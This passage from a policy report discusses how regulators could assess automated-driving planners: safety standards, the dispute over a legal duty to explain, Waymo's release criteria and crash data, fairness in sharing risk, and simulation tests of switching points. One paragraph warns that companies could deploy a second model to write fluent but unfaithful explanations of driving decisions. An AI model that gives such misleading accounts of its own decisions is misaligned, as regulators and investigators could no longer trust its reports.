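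ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a working camera can't make out a dark coat at dusk. It sorts scenarios by whether the company knows about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to find as many of the unknown ones as they can. Explanation methods could help them find these. For example, if an attribution map shows that a detector relies on the edge of the van, engineers could test it with a pedestrian who steps out from behind something else.

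ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to AI in road vehicles. It covers the safety requirements for a model, its data, its training, its testing and the argument that connects them. It treats explainability as one property that may support the argument, so a team can rely on other evidence if its model is hard to explain.

IEEE 7001, from 2021, is the only one of the four that is about transparency itself. It counts information as transparent only if it is honest, is relevant to the causes of what the system did, and suits the person who receives it. The first two conditions are close to what this field calls a faithful explanation. The standard defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users, certification bodies and accident investigators. For users, a manual with worked examples is enough for a low level, while a higher one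 requires the system to explain its most recent action on request. IEEE 7001 doesn't set minimum levels, but a regulator could use its scale to require, for example, a high level for investigators and a low one for passengers.

### The dispute over a duty to explain

Sanchi (2026), in *AI & Society*, treats explainability as a foundation of accountability. UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) records a similar view from France's expert, who called transparency the basis for trust in AI and stressed the need to check that AI systems work properly.

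The case for a legal duty to explain is strongest where a regulator or court has to decide who should be held responsible for a death. They usually have to ask what the company could have foreseen and prevented, which is hard to establish if nobody can say why the car held its speed. Gless and Ligeti (2023), in *Regulating driving automation in the European Union*, ask whether EU lawmakers neglect criminal liability by concentrating on technical standards. Supporters can also point out that tests don't reveal what a planner relies on. For example, the imitation network that braked whenever a dashboard light came on appeared to perform very well on its recordings.

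According to UNECE, Russia's expert took the opposing view at an earlier session. He argued that AI is software and therefore a design feature, so regulators should write no design requirements for it and should deal with its risks through audits. He also said that it was impossible to verify the performance of AI systems, which weakens the case for relying on behaviour alone.

A better argument for relying on behaviour is that explanation methods have a poor record. Attention often missed the objects that changed a planner's decision, and some driving models kept nearly the same trajectory after researchers reversed the models' written reasons. If the rules required a company to explain every manoeuvre, the cheapest way to comply could be to train a second model to write fluent explanations. An assessor who found them convincing might then spend less time on the test results. Investigators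 of the Tempe crash also found the fault that mattered without needing to explain the classifier.

Supporters of a duty to explain can answer that the Tempe crash was a favourable case for investigators, because Uber's engineers had written the rule that discarded the tracking history and investigators could read it. If a single neural network had been driving, there would have been no such rule to read. To guard against misleading explanations, the law could require companies to test them. A company that says the car slowed because of a pedestrian would have to remove the pedestrian from the recording, rerun the software and show that the car no longer slows.

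The other side replies that this test is itself behavioural evidence, so a regulator could demand the rerun directly, without the explanation. A strict duty to explain might also rule out a planner that hits fewer people but whose decisions can't be explained. It is unclear how often regulators would face that choice, because the evidence that CW-Net changes performance only slightly on average comes from one experimental planner.

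Someone still has to choose which scenes to rerun from an unlimited number, and explanations can help with that even if they are sometimes wrong. A false lead wastes an engineer's afternoon, whereas a false statement in a safety case could put a dangerous car on the road. The present evidence therefore favours a duty to keep the exact model and the sensor recordings, and to let an independent assessor rerun them with changes, over a duty to explain each decision. Without the records, an offence like the one in section 24 of the UK Act would be hard to enforce against a false explanation. To show that a pedestrian had no influence on the plan, for example, a prosecutor would need to run the same model on the same scene.

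## What would engineers and regulators need to know about how a system weighs risk?

An assessor who reruns a company's software on a recorded scene can check whether the car slows beside a van. To judge whether the whole fleet is safe enough, the assessor also needs a standard for how much risk is acceptable. The robotaxi company Waymo (2025) acknowledges that its industry has no consensus on how to show that a system is ready for the road.

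### Three standards for acceptable risk

A system has a positive risk balance if it is safer than human drivers. According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), companies typically express this as a lower death rate than comparable human-driven vehicles have. The paper recommends also counting injuries, comparing similar roads, and checking whether pedestrians and other vulnerable road users bear more risk. The result depends on which human drivers the company compares the system with. The human average includes crashes by drunk and distracted drivers, so a system could beat that average and still be less safe than a sober, attentive driver.

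Under the second standard, a company has to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing it until the next reduction would cost far more than the harm it prevents. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) puts a stricter test before this judgement. A system that breaks a fixed requirement fails at once, and assessors weigh likelihood and severity only for systems that pass.

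The third standard is the absence of unreasonable risk. Under ISO 26262, which covers faults in vehicle electronics, a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral concepts. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that both the UN lane-keeping regulation and EU Regulation 2022/1426 define safety this way. Both regulations use human driving as the baseline, but it remains unclear how a company should address anything beyond net accident statistics.

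A fleet can meet one standard and fail another. Suppose the fleet injures 20 people over a distance in which human drivers would injure 40, which gives it a positive risk balance. If a speed limit beside parked vans would prevent five of the 20 injuries with little downside, the risk is not yet as low as reasonably practicable. If most of the remaining victims are children outside one school, the public may still find the risk unreasonable.

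### How Waymo decides

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria that Waymo applies before it releases new software. Some of them compare the system with human drivers. In collision-avoidance tests, another road user causes a conflict, and Waymo compares its system's response with that of a simulated human driver who is sober and looking at the hazard. The system must perform about as well as the simulated driver, or better, across groups of scenarios and road users, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). Waymo also predicts collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compares the predictions with a human benchmark and with its own earlier releases.

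Two other criteria apply more directly to the decision beside the van. One is a separate review of events near pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and scooter riders, so that a good overall result doesn't hide a bad one for them. The other sets target rates for improper stops, strandings and slowdowns, which a planner would fail to meet if it protected pedestrians by stopping at every van.

Waymo doesn't publish the targets in this paper. Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet add up the risks from all sources in one calculation, so senior staff combine the twelve results by judgement, and no criterion has formal priority. An outsider therefore can't work out how many unnecessary stops Waymo would accept to prevent one injury. The people who write the safety case are independent of those who run the tests, but both groups work for Waymo.

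The company's safety board can also approve a release with limits, such as a cap on the fleet's total mileage or a gradual rollout. A mileage cap lowers the number of people the fleet could hurt, but it doesn't change how a car weighs risk beside a van.

### A more realistic human driver

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), from Delft University of Technology and Waymo, presents a model that could become a more detailed reference. Its simulated driver estimates another vehicle's distance and speed from the vehicle's apparent size and how fast that size grows. It then predicts several ways the vehicle could move, mostly ones that obey traffic rules. If the current plan keeps looking bad, evidence against it builds up until the driver searches for a new one. The simulated driver favors plans that keep to the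 desired speed and lane, avoid harsh braking or steering, keep a safe margin, and prevent a collision or at least reduce its speed.

The model keeps beliefs about what may happen separate from preferences about the outcome, so an engineer can change one without the other. Schumann and colleagues set the parameters by hand to match human data from two situations: a vehicle braking ahead and an oncoming vehicle crossing into the driver's lane. They then used the same values for a third, in which a vehicle failed to give way at an intersection. They report that the model closely reproduced when people responded, which manoeuvre they chose and how they carried it out.

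That success in a new situation supports the model, although other combinations of beliefs and preferences might also fit the data. All three conflicts involve another vehicle, so the model has not yet been tested as a reference for a pedestrian behind a van. It also measures a collision's severity by relative impact speed, which would need to change for pedestrians, who suffer far more than car occupants at the same speed. Because the model imitates real drivers, including their late reactions, a regulator would still have to decide whether matching the model is good enough.

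### What a low total can hide

Waymo publishes crash data for the 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares the number of crashes in which anyone was hurt with the number it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes with an injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
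| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| All types (calculated from the rates) | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |

All of these groups did better than they would have with human drivers, but the total alone could not have shown this. If pedestrian crashes had doubled to 186 and everything else had stayed the same, the total would have been about 360, still 65% below the figure for human drivers.

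Even the breakdown leaves out some of what a regulator would want. The figures count crashes by type, not injured people, so the person hurt in a front-to-rear crash may have been the robotaxi's passenger or the driver behind. There were too few serious-injury crashes to compare by road user, about three against an expected 58. The benefit also varies by city, with injury crashes 90% below the human rate in San Francisco but 65% below it in Los Angeles.

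Part of the reduction may come from empty cars. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared US federal crash reports on automated vehicles with a national sample of police-reported crashes. About half of the driverless vehicles that crashed were empty. Among the more serious crashes in the comparison, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones. Leaving out the empty vehicles raised the driverless figure to 44% and closed about 42% of the gap. Fewer people can get hurt when a robotaxi is empty, but this doesn't make pedestrians any safer.

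Jang also found that in rear-end crashes above a severity threshold, automated vehicles were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front. For human drivers, the two are equally common. Jang's data show no sign that automated cars are moving risk to the drivers behind them, but this could happen if they brake more abruptly than people do. That possibility matters for the van, because slowing there protects the pedestrian but shifts some risk to whoever is following.

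### The lowest total or fair shares?

*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) connects the June 2017 recommendations of Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving with later work on positive risk balance in international standards. The commission's rules allow general programming that reduces the number of injuries, but they forbid offsetting one victim against another. They also forbid people who take part in creating the risk from sacrificing those who don't.

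In 2020 a European Commission expert group (Bonnefon and colleagues) went further towards sharing risk fairly. It recommended using principles for distributing risk to handle crash dilemmas, and correcting inequalities in vulnerability between road users.

The two aims can conflict, as these invented injury figures for the same distance show.

| Driver | People in cars | Pedestrians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
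| Humans | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Planner A | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Planner B | 16 | 8 | 24 |

Planner A injures four fewer people than planner B. Its supporters can argue that most people ride in cars on some days and walk on others, so a lower total benefits almost everyone in the long run. But some people, including many children, mostly walk. Under planner A they face more danger than before so that passengers can be safer, and they don't benefit from the ride.

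Supporters of a low total can reply that equality is a poor goal by itself. A planner that injured 20 people in each group would be equal but worse for both groups than planner B. A compromise would be to minimise total injuries on the condition that no group is worse off than with human drivers. Planner B meets this condition and planner A doesn't. This seems the most workable rule for a regulator, who can check it against crash data, but it means accepting four more injuries with planner B than with planner A. The result also depends on how the regulator defines the groups, because pedestrians as a whole could be safer while wheelchair users are in more danger.

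#### Passing a cyclist

Most driving decisions involve much smaller stakes. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, object that the European group's recommendations assume an unavoidable crash and so don't fully address routine choices. They interviewed 18 experts about one such choice, whether an automated car should overtake a cyclist riding at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid overtaking, but the opposite lane is empty and the car's passenger has an important meeting.

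If the car overtakes, the passenger saves time and the cyclist bears most of the risk. The experts consistently put safety first and were flexible about the road rule. Their views on efficiency, comfort and public acceptance depended more on the circumstances. Suryana and colleagues use these answers to derive a framework that lets a car deviate from the law when strict compliance would undermine more important values.

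An order of priorities like this helps with design, but a planner needs quantities. "Safety first" doesn't settle whether passing with 1.5 metres of clearance is acceptable to save the passenger a minute. Twelve of the experts were academics, and the team found its first participants through its own professional networks, so the experts' agreement doesn't establish what cyclists would accept.

### Finding the switching point

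Many planners have no written weights to show a regulator. Engineers can still measure the trade-offs in closed-loop simulation, where the car's choices change what happens next. For the van, the test would go like this:

1. Set up the street with no hazard and record the car's normal speed past the van.
2. Add a half-hidden pedestrian and vary the probability. If the planner accepts a score such as q, the tester sets it directly. For an end-to-end model, the tester varies how much of the person is visible, and uses labelled recordings to find out how often a patch like that was a pedestrian.
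3. Vary the severity by changing the car's approach speed or replacing the pedestrian with a cyclist or a car.
4. Run each combination many times, with small variations in timing and position, and record whether the car slows and how early.
5. Find the probability at which the car slows in half of the runs. This is the switching point. Plot it for each type of road user.

The test takes 6,000 runs, a modest number for a simulator, if it covers ten levels of probability, four types of road user and three speeds, with 50 runs of each combination.

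In the earlier example, slowing cost 0.7, and a pedestrian behind the van stepped out one time in five. If the planner minimises expected cost, the switching point gives the extra harm it assigns to a collision at full speed compared with one at reduced speed:

extra harm = cost of slowing / (chance of moving out × switching point)

The pedestrian's switching point of 4.1% gives 85, as before. The other two rows are invented and use the same penalty for slowing and the same one-in-five chance.

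| Half-hidden road user | Switching point | Implied extra harm |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 4.1% | 85 |
| Cyclist | 7% | 50 |
| Car about to pull out | 14% | 25 |

No study appears to have published such a plot for a driving planner. The closest studies search for crashes or identify relevant objects. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) tested OpenPilot, a widely used driving system, in simulated traffic that imitated normal human behaviour. According to the paper, the simulator had no radar model, although most cars with OpenPilot have radar, so the real cars might have avoided some of the crashes. A switching point measured in simulation would have the same weakness, because a car with better sensors might slow down on weaker evidence. Researchers could extend the object-removal test by Lusvarghi and Gozalvez by varying an object's probability instead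 of deleting it.

### What behaviour can't separate

Different probability estimates and harm values can produce exactly the same driving, so the table alone doesn't show that the planner assigns less harm to hitting a cyclist than a pedestrian, though an engineer might read it that way. If the planner puts the chance of a half-hidden cyclist moving out at 12% rather than 20%, the same switching point of 7% implies an extra harm of 83, almost the same as for a pedestrian. The planner may also have trouble recognising half-hidden cyclists, so that more of the cyclist must be visible before it reacts.

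Tests also can't determine the scale of the weights, because multiplying every weight by ten, including the weight on delay, would leave the car's driving unchanged. They can recover only ratios, such as a pedestrian counting 1.7 times as much as a cyclist, and even those depend on assumptions about the probabilities the planner uses.

The planner's decision rule is also unknown, because different rules can lead to the same behaviour. At q = 0.02, the planner that averaged the worst 5% of outcomes and the one that minimised expected cost with a doubled penalty both slowed down. More tests can sometimes distinguish such planners. Once the chance of a collision exceeds 5%, every outcome in the worst 5% is a collision, so raising the chance doesn't raise their average. A tester could lower the chance from 20% to 10% in a scene where slowing has a high cost. The first planner would make the same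 choice at both levels, while the second might slow down at 20% but hold its speed at 10%.

In a modular pipeline, engineers can also narrow down why the car treats cyclists and pedestrians differently by giving the planner a correct object list. If the difference disappears, it came from perception. With an end-to-end model, they can only put the cyclist in full view. This reduces doubt about detection, but they still can't tell whether the difference comes from how the model predicts movement or how it weighs harm.

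A regulator doesn't always need to know why a car requires stronger evidence before it slows for a cyclist, because cyclists are less safe near that car whatever the reason. The regulator can limit how much evidence the car may require and leave the company to find the cause, which its engineers need to know to make the repair.

### A minimum record

The record below covers what engineers, the assessors who approve a system, and the investigators who examine a crash would need to know. The last column compares it with Waymo's published criteria, the recorder rules and published research. Other companies may do more internally.

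| Item | Engineer | Assessor | Investigator | Supplied now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration by object type | Scores against outcomes, by distance and light | The same, plus missed objects, independently checked | The score in this scene and its record in similar scenes | In research |
| Harm values or switching points | All weights, or the full test results | Switching points by road user | Values in the installed version | Research planners only |
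| Decision rule | Formula, thresholds and code | Formula and thresholds | Options rejected and their scores | Research planners only |
| Sensitivity to errors | Which errors change the choice | How often likely errors change it | Whether a likely error would have changed it here | In part |
| Backup interventions | Each one, with the plan it replaced | Rate by road user | Which component gave the final command | In part |
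| Changes after updates | All tests repeated | Any group that is worse off | Exact software version | In part |

Engineers and regulators need calibration figures first because nobody can interpret the other items without them. They need separate figures for each type of object, since an average can hide poor calibration on rare types. Researchers publish calibration figures by object type on public datasets, but Waymo's twelve criteria, as published, include none.

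Regulators need to see the harm values, or the switching points used in their place, because the public would want to debate them and a regulator can't object to a trade-off it hasn't seen. Geisslinger and colleagues published their planner's harm formula and principles, whereas Waymo's paper leaves out even the targets. Regulators also need the decision rule, because planners with the same values can still choose differently. Investigators need a record of the options the system rejected as well, but the recorder rules don't require one.

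Assessors can use sensitivity to judge how much to rely on a decision. If the planner switches at 4.1%, a tiny error could change a decision made at a score of 4%, but most errors would not change one made at 30%. The engineer can shift the scores by the amount the calibration tests suggest and count how many decisions change. The UN rules require companies to describe how a system responds to failures, and Waymo analyses the hazards of malfunctions and inadequate functions, but neither is the same as publishing how often a wrong probability would change the plan.

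The record should include backup interventions because the outcome can be good even when the system's plan was bad, as in CW-Net's cyclist test. An assessor who counted only collisions would have found nothing wrong in that test. The UN lane-keeping rules already require a record of when an emergency manoeuvre starts, but not of the plan it replaced.

An update can change a switching point without anyone deciding to change it. For example, training on new recordings might improve the total but also raise the cyclist's switching point from 7% to 12%. Waymo compares each release's predicted collisions with those of earlier releases and monitors the cars during a gradual rollout, so it already collects part of this information internally. Running the same simulated tests before every release would also reveal changes that haven't yet caused a crash.

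Regulators should receive these items as data fields, because operators' written narratives leave out a lot. Jang used a language model to classify crashes from these narratives. The recorded points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle did the striking in 26 of the crashes, but the model identified only seven of those from the narratives. In 46% of the crashes where a data field named a police agency, the narrative never mentioned the police.
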